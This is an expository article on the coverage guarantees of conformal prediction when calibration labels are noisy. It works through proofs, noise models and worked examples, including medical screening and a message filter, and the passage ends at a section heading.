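# Conformal prediction when the calibration labels are noisy

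## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and about which label?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a margin of error to a model's predictions. Instead of a single answer, such as "cat", it returns a set of answers, such as "cat or dog", and the sets contain the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version in 1998. The method requires no assumptions about how the model works and very few about the data, which makes it attractive for neural networks, whose errors are hard to analyse directly.

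Conformal prediction needs a batch of examples with known answers. People supply most of those answers and sometimes get them wrong, as when a radiologist misreads a scan or an annotator clicks the wrong button. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Romano, 2023) cites an analysis of ten heavily used datasets that found 3.4% of labels wrong on average, and 6% in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Whether the promised 90% still holds despite such mistakes depends on how the method uses the labels.

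### From scores to sets

The most common version is split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper. The method has five steps.

1. Train a model on one part of the data. In a classification problem with K classes, the model assigns to each input x a predicted probability p̂(y | x) for every label y.
2. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that is large when label y fits input x badly according to the model. The simplest choice is 1 − p̂(y | x).
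3. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training. These form the calibration set. Compute the score of each example with its own label, Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).
4. Sort the n scores. The threshold q̂ is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of them, where 1 − α is the target coverage and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If that rank is larger than n, set q̂ to infinity.
5. For a new input x, return every label that scores at or below the threshold: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

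Suppose the calibration set has nine examples, with scores 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.19, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.83. For a target of 80%, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.55, and the set contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.45. For 90%, the rank is 9 and the threshold is 0.83, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.17. Nine examples are too few to give a useful set at 95%. The rank is ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there is no tenth score, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all K labels.

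### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the n calibration examples and the test example (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Training did not use these examples, so the score is a fixed function, and the n + 1 scores S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ are exchangeable too. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. The test score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1.

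Write k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and take k ≤ n, since otherwise the set contains everything and cannot miss. The true label enters the set exactly when the test score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below the test score, in other words when the test score has rank k or lower. Therefore

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

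Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). If scores can tie, the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may fail. In the example with nine scores, the test score has ten equally likely ranks, and at the 80% target the set contains the true label in eight of them. The "+1" in the formula matters for small n. With ten calibration scores, a user who took the eighth smallest would get coverage of 8/11, about 73%, while using the ninth, as the formula requires, gives 9/11, about 82%.

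The coverage guarantee does not require a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores are random noise, the prediction sets become random samples of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage but otherwise useless. A better model gives smaller sets at the same coverage.

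The guaranteed probability is an average over both calibration sets and test inputs. For any one calibration set, coverage on future inputs is a fixed number near the target. If the examples are independent and there are no tied scores, that number follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With nine scores and an 80% target, this is Beta(8, 2), and about one calibration set in five gives coverage below 70%. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 examples.

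### Two scores for classification

The score 1 − p̂(y | x) goes by the name HPS, for homogeneous prediction sets, because it applies the same probability cut-off to every input. Its main rival is the APS score (adaptive prediction sets). To compute it, list the labels from most to least probable and add up the predicted probabilities from the top until reaching y:

s(x, y) = (sum of p̂(y′ | x) over all labels y′ more probable than y) + p̂(y | x).

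A randomised variant multiplies the last term by a random number between 0 and 1. The table applies both scores to three photographs, with predicted probabilities in the order cat, dog, fox, wolf. The two thresholds differ because each score is calibrated separately. The values here are illustrative.

| Predicted probabilities | HPS scores | Set at HPS threshold 0.55 | APS scores | Set at APS threshold 0.96 |
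|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 | cat | 0.93, 0.97, 0.99, 1.00 | cat |
| 0.48, 0.47, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.52, 0.53, 0.97, 0.98 | cat, dog | 0.48, 0.95, 0.98, 1.00 | cat, dog |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | none | 0.40, 0.70, 0.90, 1.00 | cat, dog, fox |

In the last row, the model gives no label a high probability, and HPS returns an empty set where APS returns three labels. HPS gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. APS can also return an empty set, when the top probability alone exceeds the threshold, but in practice users adjust the rule to prevent this. Under either score, a set always consists of the model's top-ranked labels down to some point, which matters once the labels are noisy.

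### What a covered label does and does not imply

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all inputs. In a screening programme where 95 scans in 100 are normal and five show cancer, prediction sets that contain the right label for 94% of the normal scans and 14% of the cancers have a marginal coverage of 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 90%. These sets meet a 90% guarantee even though they omit the right label for most of the cancers.

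Label-conditional coverage rules this out. It requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = k) ≥ 1 − α for every class k. To achieve it, the user computes a separate threshold q̂ₖ from the calibration examples of class k alone, and includes label k in the set for x if s(x, k) ≤ q̂ₖ. The rank argument then applies within each class. At a 90% target, each class needs at least nine calibration examples, because with eight the required rank is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, and the label then enters every set. Coverage of 90% at each individual input would be stronger still, but it cannot be usefully guaranteed without further assumptions. For continuous inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that essentially no method can improve on the trivial rule that returns all labels with probability 1 − α and none otherwise.

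Coverage also differs from having accurate probabilities. Forecasters call a model calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, but conformal prediction does not require this. Suppose a model assigns 0.99 to its top label on every input, 0.006 to the second and 0.004 to the third, while the top label is actually right 85% of the time, the second 12% and the third 3%. The true label's HPS score is then 0.01 for 85% of inputs, 0.994 for 12% and 0.996 for 3%, so with a large calibration set the 90% threshold is 0.994. Every set holds the top two labels and contains the true one 97% of the time, which exceeds 90% because many scores are tied. The sets are therefore valid even though the model is badly overconfident. A 90% target also does not mean that each particular set has a 90% chance of containing the true label, since an empty set never contains it.

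### When the recorded label is not the true one

So far we have assumed that the calibration labels are correct. Now let Y be the clean label, which nobody observes, and Ỹ the recorded noisy label, which may be wrong. The user can compute only the scores s(Xᵢ, Ỹᵢ), so the threshold must come from those.

The proof above also holds with Ỹ in place of Y, because the recorded pairs (Xᵢ, Ỹᵢ) are exchangeable with the pair that the same labelling process would produce for the test input. The resulting set therefore contains the noisy test label with probability at least 1 − α, as Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) note in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*. But a patient wants the set to contain the actual diagnosis, rather than the label a hurried radiologist would have recorded. The proof does not guarantee this, because the clean test pair (X, Y) is in general not exchangeable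 with the noisy calibration pairs. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026) are referring to this mismatch when they write, in *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, that corruption violates the assumption of independent draws from a single distribution.

How far the two labels drift apart depends on how the errors arise. An annotator who clicks at random on one image in twenty produces uniform noise: with probability ε, here 0.05, a label drawn evenly from all K classes replaces the true one. The random draw sometimes hits the true label, so the share of wrong labels is ε(K − 1)/K, or 4.5% with ten classes. At every input x, the probability of each noisy label follows from that of the clean label by a simple formula:

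P(Ỹ = j | X = x) = (1 − ε) P(Y = j | X = x) + ε/K.

Einbinder and colleagues call this model "random flip" and use "uniform noise" for a wider family.

Other labeling mistakes run mostly in one direction. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of medical scans, few of which show disease, and whose readers are apt to record abnormal scans as normal. If the chance of each error depends only on the true class, the noise is class-dependent, and a noise matrix with entries Tᵢⱼ = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i) describes it completely. For readers who miss 20% of abnormal scans and raise a false alarm on 1% of normal ones, the row for normal scans is (0.99, 0.01) and the row for abnormal scans is (0.20, 0.80). Uniform noise is the special case in which every off-diagonal entry equals ε/K.

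The probability of a labeling error often depends on the input as well as the true class. For example, an annotator is more likely to label a husky as a wolf in a blurred photograph than in a sharp one. Describing this input-dependent noise would require a separate noise matrix for every input.

### The gap between clean and noisy coverage

A short identity covers all of these cases. Fix a threshold q and write

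F(q) = P(s(X, Y) ≤ q) and F̃(q) = P(s(X, Ỹ) ≤ q).

F is the distribution function of the scores of clean labels, and F̃ that of the scores of noisy labels. A label belongs to the set exactly when its score is at most q, so F(q) is the clean coverage, F̃(q) is the noisy coverage, and

clean coverage − noisy coverage = F(q) − F̃(q).

This holds for any model, any score and any noise. In practice the threshold q̂ comes from the noisy calibration set and varies with it, but it is independent of the test example when the examples are independent draws. Averaging over q̂ and using the guarantee for the noisy label gives

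P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α + E[F(q̂) − F̃(q̂)],

and without ties the left side exceeds the right by at most 1/(n + 1). Apart from that small term, the gap between the two score distributions is the whole effect of label noise on marginal coverage.

Only examples with a wrong recorded label contribute to the gap between clean and noisy coverage. The gap equals the share of examples where the set contains the clean label but omits the noisy one, minus the share where it contains the noisy label but omits the clean one. Einbinder and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by about 50 people. They treated the majority vote as the clean label and a single annotator's choice as the noisy one. The two disagreed on about 5% of the images. With a 90% target, the sets contained the majority vote 90% of the time when calibrated on majority votes,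 and about 93% of the time when calibrated on the single annotator's labels. Noisy coverage in the second case is about 90% by the theorem, so the gap is about three points.

The majority label and the annotator's label differed on only 5% of images, so the gap could not have exceeded five points in either direction. The three-point gap means that the set contained the majority label but not the annotator's on between 3% and 4% of images, and the annotator's but not the majority label on at most 1%. The classifier's top prediction showed a similar gap, matching 93% of the clean labels and 90% of the noisy ones.

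Label errors generally raise coverage of the true labels above the target when the recorded labels are harder to predict than the true ones, and lower it below the target when the recorded labels are easier to predict.

Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, prove the corresponding result for each class k, using prediction sets with a separate threshold q̂ₖ per class. Let Fₖ be the distribution function of s(X, k) among inputs whose true class is k, and F̃ₖ the same among inputs whose recorded class is k. Coverage for true class k is at least 1 − α + E[Fₖ(q̂ₖ) − F̃ₖ(q̂ₖ)]. If the scores have no ties, coverage exceeds this bound by at most 1/(nₖ + 1), where nₖ is the number of calibration examples with recorded label k. They call the difference Fₖ − F̃ₖ the "coverage inflation factor", though it too can be negative. Here the two functions describe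 different groups of inputs. For example, the scans recorded as "normal" include some abnormal ones, whose scores for the label "normal" help to set the threshold for that class.

A user can estimate F̃ from the calibration set by counting how many noisy scores fall below each value. Estimating F in the same way requires clean labels. Without them, any claim about clean coverage needs an assumption about how the label errors arise, in order to link F to F̃.

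## When does calibration on noisy labels still cover the true label?

Clean coverage differs from noisy coverage by F(q) − F̃(q), so the original guarantee survives under any assumption that keeps this difference from being negative. Einbinder and colleagues start from the most direct one:

F̃(t) ≤ F(t) for every t.

If noisy labels score at or below every cut-off no more often than clean labels do, then sets calibrated on noisy labels contain the clean label with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance, or say that the noisy scores are stochastically larger than the clean ones.

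The proof takes two lines. The threshold q̂ varies with the calibration set, but F(q̂) − F̃(q̂) is at least zero wherever it lands, and so is its average. The coverage-gap identity then gives

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α + E[F(q̂) − F̃(q̂)] ≥ 1 − α.

If F also exceeds F̃ by at most u at every score, and no two scores tie, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) + u.

The assumption compares each distribution as a whole, so a wrong label may score lower than the true one on some images as long as the opposite happens often enough on others. Since F is unknown, the theorem is useful mainly when what we know about the labeling errors implies the ordering.

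### Noise that spreads the probabilities out

For classification, Einbinder and colleagues replace the assumption about scores with three conditions, which must hold at every input x.

1. The noise moves every class probability toward 1/K, or at least no further away: |P(Ỹ = i | x) − 1/K| ≤ |P(Y = i | x) − 1/K| for every class i.
2. The noise keeps the order of the classes, so the most likely clean label is also the most likely noisy label, and so on down the list.
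3. The prediction set contains the most likely labels. No label outside it has a higher noisy probability than a label inside it.

Clean coverage is then at least 1 − α. The first two conditions define the family that Einbinder and colleagues call "uniform noise". Dispersive noise is a clearer term, because random replacement is only one member of the family. Random replacement shrinks each class probability's distance from 1/K by the same factor, 1 − ε, but other dispersive noise may shrink these distances unevenly, for example by turning clean probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The strength of the noise may also vary between inputs.

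To prove the result, fix an input, write pᵢ and p̃ᵢ for the clean and noisy probabilities of label i, and let δᵢ = pᵢ − p̃ᵢ. At this input, clean coverage minus noisy coverage is the sum of δᵢ over the labels in the prediction set, so it is enough to show that this sum is not negative.

The noise doesn't change the order of the labels, so if they are numbered from most to least likely, a non-empty set has the form {1, …, m}. The noise moves each probability toward 1/K, so δᵢ ≥ 0 when pᵢ ≥ 1/K and δᵢ ≤ 0 when pᵢ < 1/K. If all m labels in the set have pᵢ ≥ 1/K, the δᵢ in the set sum to at least zero. Otherwise, every label outside the set has pᵢ < 1/K, so the δᵢ outside the set sum to at most zero. All K differences sum to zero because the clean and noisy probabilities each sum to 1, so the δᵢ in the set must again sum to at least zero. Averaging over inputs gives clean coverage ≥ noisy coverage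 ≥ 1 − α.

The table applies this argument to one photograph, with four classes and a random label replacing the true one with probability ε = 0.2. The last column is the running total of the differences from the top, which is the gain in coverage for a set that stops at that row.

| Label | Clean probability | Noisy probability | Difference δ | Clean minus noisy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.600 | 0.530 | +0.070 | 0.070 |
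| dog | 0.300 | 0.290 | +0.010 | 0.080 |
| fox | 0.080 | 0.114 | −0.034 | 0.046 |
| wolf | 0.020 | 0.066 | −0.046 | 0.000 |

The set {cat, dog} contains the clean label with probability 90% and the noisy label with probability 82%. A set containing only "wolf" is less likely to contain the clean label (2%) than the noisy one (6.6%), so the sets must hold the most likely labels for clean coverage to be at least as high as noisy coverage.

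It also matters that the noise keeps the labels in the same order of probability. Suppose the noise turns clean probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 into 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. Every value has moved closer to 1/3, but the most likely clean label is now the least likely noisy one. A set containing only one of the other two labels covers the noisy label 35% of the time and the clean label only 30%.

HPS and APS sets satisfy the third condition whenever the model ranks the labels in the right order, even if its probabilities are badly wrong. In principle, the model can even be trained on noisy labels, since dispersive noise leaves the ranking unchanged. No real classifier ranks every label correctly at every input, but many mistakes don't push clean coverage below noisy coverage. In the table, for example, a model that swaps fox and wolf might return {cat, dog, wolf}, which still covers the clean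 label 92% of the time and the noisy label 88.6% of the time.

Human errors often violate the first condition, because people confuse classes that look alike. Suppose annotators record 20% of cats as dogs and make no other mistakes. For the same photograph, the noisy probabilities become 0.48, 0.42, 0.08 and 0.02, which moves "dog" away from 1/4. Yet the set {cat} covers 60% of clean labels and 48% of noisy ones, and {cat, dog} covers 90% of both. The proof works whenever the order is unchanged and, for every m, the total clean probability of the m most likely labels is at least their total noisy probability. Moving each probability toward 1/K is one way to ensure that. If annotators recorded 40% of cats as dogs, "dog" would overtake "cat", and the set {dog} would cover 54% of noisy labels but only 30% of clean ones.

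### How far above the target coverage can rise

Under random replacement, each difference is δᵢ = ε(pᵢ − 1/K). A set with m labels and total clean probability p therefore gains ε(p − m/K). An empty set gains nothing, and any other set has p ≤ 1 and m ≥ 1, so the gain is at most ε(K − 1)/K. Under the same ranking condition, and with no tied scores for the upper bound,

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) + ε(K − 1)/K.

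The last term equals the share of wrong labels. With ten classes, ε = 0.05, 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage of the true label lies between 90% and 94.6%.

For other dispersive noise, the gain at one input is at most ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̃ᵢ|, the total variation distance between the clean and noisy probabilities. Averaging this distance over inputs gives a valid upper bound on coverage. Einbinder and colleagues give a smaller, incorrect bound that compares only the overall class frequencies, P(Y = i) and P(Ỹ = i).

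In one counterexample to the printed bound, ten classes are equally common, a perfect model identifies each image's class with certainty, and labels are randomly replaced with ε = 0.05. Each class still makes up 10% of the recorded labels, so the bound would cap coverage at 90% plus 1/(n + 1). The recorded label matches the true class 95.5% of the time. With a large calibration set and tiny score differences to break ties, the prediction set at the 90% threshold contains the true class on 0.90/0.955 = 94.2% of images and is empty on the rest, so clean coverage is above the cap. The mistake is averaging over inputs before taking absolute values, which lets changes at different inputs cancel. The bound for random replacement is unaffected because it holds at each input separately.

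### What the experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues tested random label errors on simulated data with ten classes and 100 input features. They used 50,000 examples for training and 5,000 each for calibration and testing, and repeated the calibration–test split 100 times. They changed 5% of the labels in the training and calibration data, always to a different class. With a 90% target, an oracle classifier that knows the label probabilities covered about 94% of clean test labels. The theoretical maximum is 95%, since 5% of the labels are wrong.

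Coverage rose similarly with a small neural network, although the network isn't guaranteed to rank the labels correctly. Coverage also rose when the errors followed the oracle's own confusions between classes, a case outside the theorem for dispersive noise. The extra coverage comes from larger prediction sets.

In the CIFAR-10H experiment with real annotators, coverage rose from 90% to about 93%. Using the majority label as the target favours a rise. Each image has a single majority label, with a clean probability of 1, while individual votes spread over several labels. The classifier ranked the majority label first on 93% of the images. For these images, every non-empty prediction set contains the majority label, so clean coverage cannot be lower than noisy coverage. The result therefore fits the theory well, but it does not show what happens when annotators share a mistake, because a mistake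 made by most of them becomes the "clean" label.

Einbinder and colleagues at first drew a broader conclusion from much the same evidence. In the title of their 2022 preprint, they called conformal prediction "robust to label noise", and in the abstract they described correction as unnecessary "except for pathological data distributions or noise sources". In the abstract of the 2024 article, they limited the claim to noise that "is dispersive and increases variability".

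Meanwhile, the theorems became more general. For classification, the preprint proved the lower bound only for random replacement. With the HPS score, it also required the exact noisy probabilities and a replacement rate ε of at most (1 − 1/K)², which is 25% for two classes. The 2024 theorem covers all dispersive noise and requires only a correct ranking. The article still suggests that conformal prediction needs no modification in most practical settings. Whether this is true depends on the mistakes annotators make, and CIFAR-10H is the article's only evidence from real annotators for ordinary single-label classification.

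### When some classes attract more errors than others

Class-dependent noise need not be dispersive. Sesia and colleagues give a different condition for it, which applies to sets with a separate threshold for each class and protects label-conditional coverage. Let Gₖₗ(t) be the probability that label k scores at or below t on an input whose true class is l. When l = k, this is the function Fₖ from the coverage result for individual classes. The condition is

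Gₖₗ(t) ≤ Fₖ(t) for every t and every pair of different classes k and l.

In other words, label k must tend to score lower on inputs that truly belong to class k than on inputs from any other class. For the HPS score, Sesia and colleagues interpret this as requiring a model accurate enough to preserve, on average, the ranking of the most likely labels.

The inputs recorded as class k are a mixture of inputs from several true classes. Write Mₖₗ = P(Y = l | Ỹ = k) for the share that truly belongs to class l. Because the errors depend only on the true class, the scores of these inputs follow the same mixture:

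F̃ₖ(t) = Σₗ Mₖₗ Gₖₗ(t) ≤ Fₖ(t).

The inequality holds because every Gₖₗ is at most Fₖ and the shares add up to 1. The difference Fₖ − F̃ₖ is therefore never negative, and coverage for each true class is at least 1 − α. This holds for any noise matrix, though the matrix affects how far coverage exceeds the target.

Suppose 5% of the scans in a screening programme are abnormal, and the readers again miss 20% of those and raise a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Then 4% of all scans are abnormal and recorded as such, while 0.95% are false alarms, so about 19% of the scans recorded as abnormal are normal. Now suppose a threshold admits the label "abnormal" on 95% of truly abnormal scans and 10% of normal ones. It admits the label on only 0.81 × 95% + 0.19 × 10%, or about 79%, of the scans recorded as abnormal. Calibration must raise the threshold further to reach 90% on the recorded labels, which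 keeps coverage of the truly abnormal scans at 95% or higher.

Sesia and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to check their condition in practice. The functions Gₖₗ and Fₖ group inputs by true class, but the calibration data contain only the recorded class. With three or more classes, each observed difference between recorded classes combines several differences between true classes, and separating them requires the noise matrix.

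Two classes are an exception. Let G̃ₖₗ be the counterpart of Gₖₗ for inputs recorded as class l. Then

F̃ₖ − G̃ₖₗ = (Mₖₖ − Mₗₖ)(Fₖ − Gₖₗ).

In the screening example, 81% of the scans recorded as abnormal are truly abnormal, compared with about 1% of those recorded as normal, so the factor Mₖₖ − Mₗₖ is positive. The required ordering then holds for the recorded classes exactly when it holds for the true classes, so a user can check it by estimating both functions on the left from noisy data. This check still assumes that the errors depend only on the true class, which the user cannot confirm from noisy labels alone.

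With a single threshold for all classes, Einbinder and colleagues find that the noisy scores are stochastically larger under every mix of class frequencies only if they are stochastically larger within each true class. This means that the label errors in each class must tend to move examples to labels with higher scores. This condition also depends on scores grouped by true class, and they conclude that it is impossible to say which noise matrices preserve coverage without assumptions about the model and the score.

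### Guarantees that hold only for high targets

For a single coverage target, F̃ ≤ F only needs to hold near the threshold for that target. Suppose the two functions cross once, at a score of 0.6, where both equal 75%. A 90% target puts the threshold near 0.9, where F̃ is 90% and F is 95%, so clean coverage is about 95%. A 60% target puts the threshold near 0.4, where F̃ is 60% and F is 55%, so clean coverage is only about 55%. With a large calibration set, the guarantee holds for α below a limit α*, which is 0.25 in this example.

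Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, use results of this kind to recommend sets of medical treatments. Nobody observes which treatment would have been best for a patient, so an algorithm's estimate serves as the noisy label. They list three orderings of the scores and state that any one of them guarantees coverage for α up to some α*:

- The noisy scores are stochastically larger than the clean ones, in which case α* = 1.
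- The clean scores have second-order stochastic dominance over the noisy ones, meaning that the area under F̃ up to any score t is at least as large as the area under F.
- The noisy scores dominate in the monotone convex order. This means that E[u(noisy score)] ≥ E[u(clean score)] for every non-decreasing convex function u, which favours larger scores and a longer upper tail.

They credit these conditions to *Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects* (Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan, 2023), which is not about label errors. An individual treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome with a treatment and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so Alaa and colleagues calibrate on a substitute computed from the observed outcome. The substitute corresponds to the noisy label, and the true effect corresponds to the clean label.

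*Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) quotes the theorem with the same three conditions, but Alaa and colleagues omit second-order dominance from their revised text. Second-order dominance does not guarantee clean coverage. If every noisy score equals the clean score minus 0.1, then F̃ is at least as large as F everywhere and the condition holds, but the threshold is too low and clean coverage falls short whatever the target.

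The revised theorem keeps the monotone convex order and adds the requirement that F̃ − F changes sign only finitely many times. Let v* be the last score at which the two functions cross, and set α* = 1 − F̃(v*). For α below α*, clean coverage is at least

1 − α − exp(−2n(α* − α)²).

The exponential term bounds the probability that a finite calibration set puts the threshold below v*. With α = 0.1 and α* = 0.25, the bound is about 0.01 at n = 100. With α* = 0.12, it is still 0.45 at n = 1,000, so the theorem guarantees only 45% coverage.

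The user does not know α*, because locating the last crossing requires F. Alaa and colleagues warn that α* can be arbitrarily small, so a 90% target may lie outside the guaranteed range. For treatment effects, Tao and colleagues prove that no positive lower limit on α* can hold for all data distributions unless the prediction intervals have infinite expected length. Their proof relies on the fact that nobody sees both outcomes for one person, and does not carry over directly to a finite list of classes.

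Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues try to widen the guaranteed range by adding noise on purpose. They replace a share r of the estimated labels in the calibration set with randomly drawn treatments. If random treatments have stochastically larger scores than both the estimated and the truly best treatments, coverage reaches the target once r is large enough.

They tested this in a simulation with four treatments, two of which were equally good for some patients. With a 90% target and labels from an accurate algorithm, the sets contained at least one of the best treatments for 97% of patients without added noise and 98% with r = 0.1. The share whose set contained every best treatment rose from 82% to 93%. The smallest sufficient r also depends on F, so in practice they suggest choosing r based on estimated patient outcomes under the recommended sets, but this choice does not guarantee coverage.

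## When do noisy labels push coverage below the target?

For example, a filter might sort messages into "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose 80% of the messages are clearly safe. The other 20% are ambiguous, and half of those are truly unsafe, but nothing in the text distinguishes them from the safe half. Human reviewers record 60% of the unsafe messages as safe and make no other mistakes, so 6% of all labels are wrong.

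A model fitted to these labels gives clear messages a 100% probability of being safe. It gives ambiguous messages 80%, because reviewers flag only 40% of the half that are unsafe. The table lists the HPS scores (one minus the predicted probability) and how often each occurs among the recorded labels and among the true ones.

| Message and label | Score | Share of recorded labels | Share of true labels |
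|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, "safe" | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Ambiguous, "safe" | 0.2 | 16% | 10% |
| Ambiguous, "unsafe" | 0.8 | 4% | 10% |

With a 95% target and a large calibration set, calibrating on the recorded labels gives a threshold of 0.2, since 96% of them score at or below it. Every prediction set is then {safe}. These sets contain the recorded label for 96% of messages but the true label for only 90%, and they miss the true label of every unsafe message. Calibrating on the true labels would have given a threshold of 0.8. Ambiguous messages would then get the set {safe, unsafe}, and every set would contain the true label. A user who tested the filter on more messages labeled by the same reviewers would measure 96% coverage and not notice the shortfall.

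For an ambiguous message, the errors change the clean label probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2. This is contractive noise, which makes the recorded labels more predictable than the true ones. (With numerical answers, the equivalent is noise that pulls measurements toward their average.) Whenever a reviewer records an unsafe message as safe, the set contains the recorded label and omits the true one, so the 6% of labels that are wrong lower coverage by six points, the most they could.

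### Separate thresholds can help

When each class has its own threshold, coverage of class k depends instead on Sesia and colleagues' coverage inflation factor, Fₖ − F̃ₖ, which can likewise be positive or negative.

In the message filter, the inflation factor is never negative. Every message that reviewers flag as unsafe is unsafe, and they miss unsafe messages at random, so the flagged ones are representative of the unsafe class. The label "unsafe" scores 0.8 on all of them, and its threshold is 0.8, as with clean labels. For the label "safe", 83% of the messages recorded as safe have a score of 0, compared with 89% of the truly safe ones. The inflation factor at that score is therefore about +6 points, and the threshold for "safe" is 0.2. Ambiguous messages now get both labels, and coverage is 100% with the same reviewers and model.

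A separate threshold protects a class only if the examples recorded under that class resemble the ones reviewers missed. They do here because the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to how hard a message is to classify. Suppose instead that half of the unsafe messages are blatant and half are subtle, and that the reviewers flag every blatant message but only one subtle message in 20. Then 20 in 21 of the messages recorded as unsafe, or 95.2%, are blatant. If the model gives the label "unsafe" a score of 0 on blatant messages and 0.95 on subtle ones, a 95% target puts the threshold for "unsafe" at 0, and the sets include "unsafe" for only half of the unsafe messages. The inflation factor at the threshold is 50% − 95.2%, or about −45 points.

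Estimating the factor from noisy data requires the noise matrix or something close to it, and leads to a corrected threshold for each class.

### Which noise matrices lower coverage

With a single threshold and class-dependent noise, the gap between clean and noisy coverage has an explicit formula. Consider inputs whose true class is j. The clean label scores at or below t with probability Fⱼ(t). An annotator records class k with probability Tⱼₖ, and label k then scores at or below t with probability Gₖⱼ(t), because the error does not depend on anything else about the input. Subtracting and averaging over the true classes gives

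F(t) − F̃(t) = Σⱼ P(Y = j) Σₖ≠ⱼ Tⱼₖ [Fⱼ(t) − Gₖⱼ(t)].

*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula as part of a proof. It shows that label errors reduce coverage when they replace the true label with one that tends to score lower on the same inputs.

The necessary and sufficient condition from Einbinder and colleagues, which the previous section gave in words, follows from the same formula. Write Gⱼⱼ for Fⱼ. The noisy scores are stochastically larger than the clean ones under every mix of class frequencies exactly when

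Σₖ Tⱼₖ Gₖⱼ(t) ≤ Fⱼ(t) for every class j and every t.

If this condition holds, the gap is never negative, because it is an average of nonnegative terms. If the condition fails for some class j, the gap is negative at some t for a population made up almost entirely of class j.

In the filter, the condition fails for unsafe messages. At t = 0.2, the left side is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the right side is 0. Unsafe messages are 10% of the total, which gives the six-point loss.

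Einbinder and colleagues state the result as a condition for coverage, but their proof is about the ordering of the scores for all class frequencies. In a particular population, mistakes in one class can offset mistakes in another, and only values of t near the threshold matter. The filter violates the condition and still reaches a 90% target exactly, with the same threshold of 0.2, while omitting "unsafe" from every set.

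Clarkson and colleagues give a simpler condition that guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for any noise matrix: Gₖⱼ(t) ≤ Fⱼ(t) for every t and every wrong label k. This means that, on inputs from each class, the true label must tend to score lower than any other label. Sesia and colleagues have a similar condition for separate thresholds, but it compares the scores of one label on inputs from different classes, whereas this single-threshold condition compares the scores of different labels on inputs from one class.

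In the filter, the label "unsafe" scores lower on unsafe messages than on safe ones, which is enough for the guarantee to hold with separate thresholds. A single threshold has no such guarantee, because "safe" scores lower than "unsafe" on unsafe messages. Rare classes are especially prone to this problem, because a model often ranks a common label first even when the input belongs to a rare class.

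### An experiment with a rare class

Einbinder and colleagues included this kind of error in their ten-class simulation. They flipped labels from the least frequent class to the most frequent one, then did the same with the next rarest class if fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. With a 90% target, coverage of the true labels fell even with the oracle classifier, whereas random flips had raised it.

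They call such errors "not uncommon in medical applications", which sits awkwardly with their view that most practical settings need no correction.

The APS score performed better than HPS in this experiment, and the filter illustrates one possible reason. Under the randomised version of APS, "safe" scores uniformly between 0 and 1 on clear messages. On ambiguous messages, "safe" scores uniformly between 0 and 0.8 and "unsafe" between 0.8 and 1. The 95% threshold is 0.95, so the prediction sets include "unsafe" for three quarters of the ambiguous messages. Clean coverage is 0.76 + 0.10 + 0.075 = 93.5%, compared with 90% for HPS. Returning the top label whenever a set would be empty raises coverage to 97.5%.

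All of HPS's misses fall on ambiguous messages, where the set {safe} covers only 80% of the recorded labels. APS targets about 95% coverage at every input, so it includes the less likely label more often than HPS does. This recovers much of the lost coverage in this example, but APS still falls short of the target without the rule against empty sets.

### A bad score exists for almost any noise

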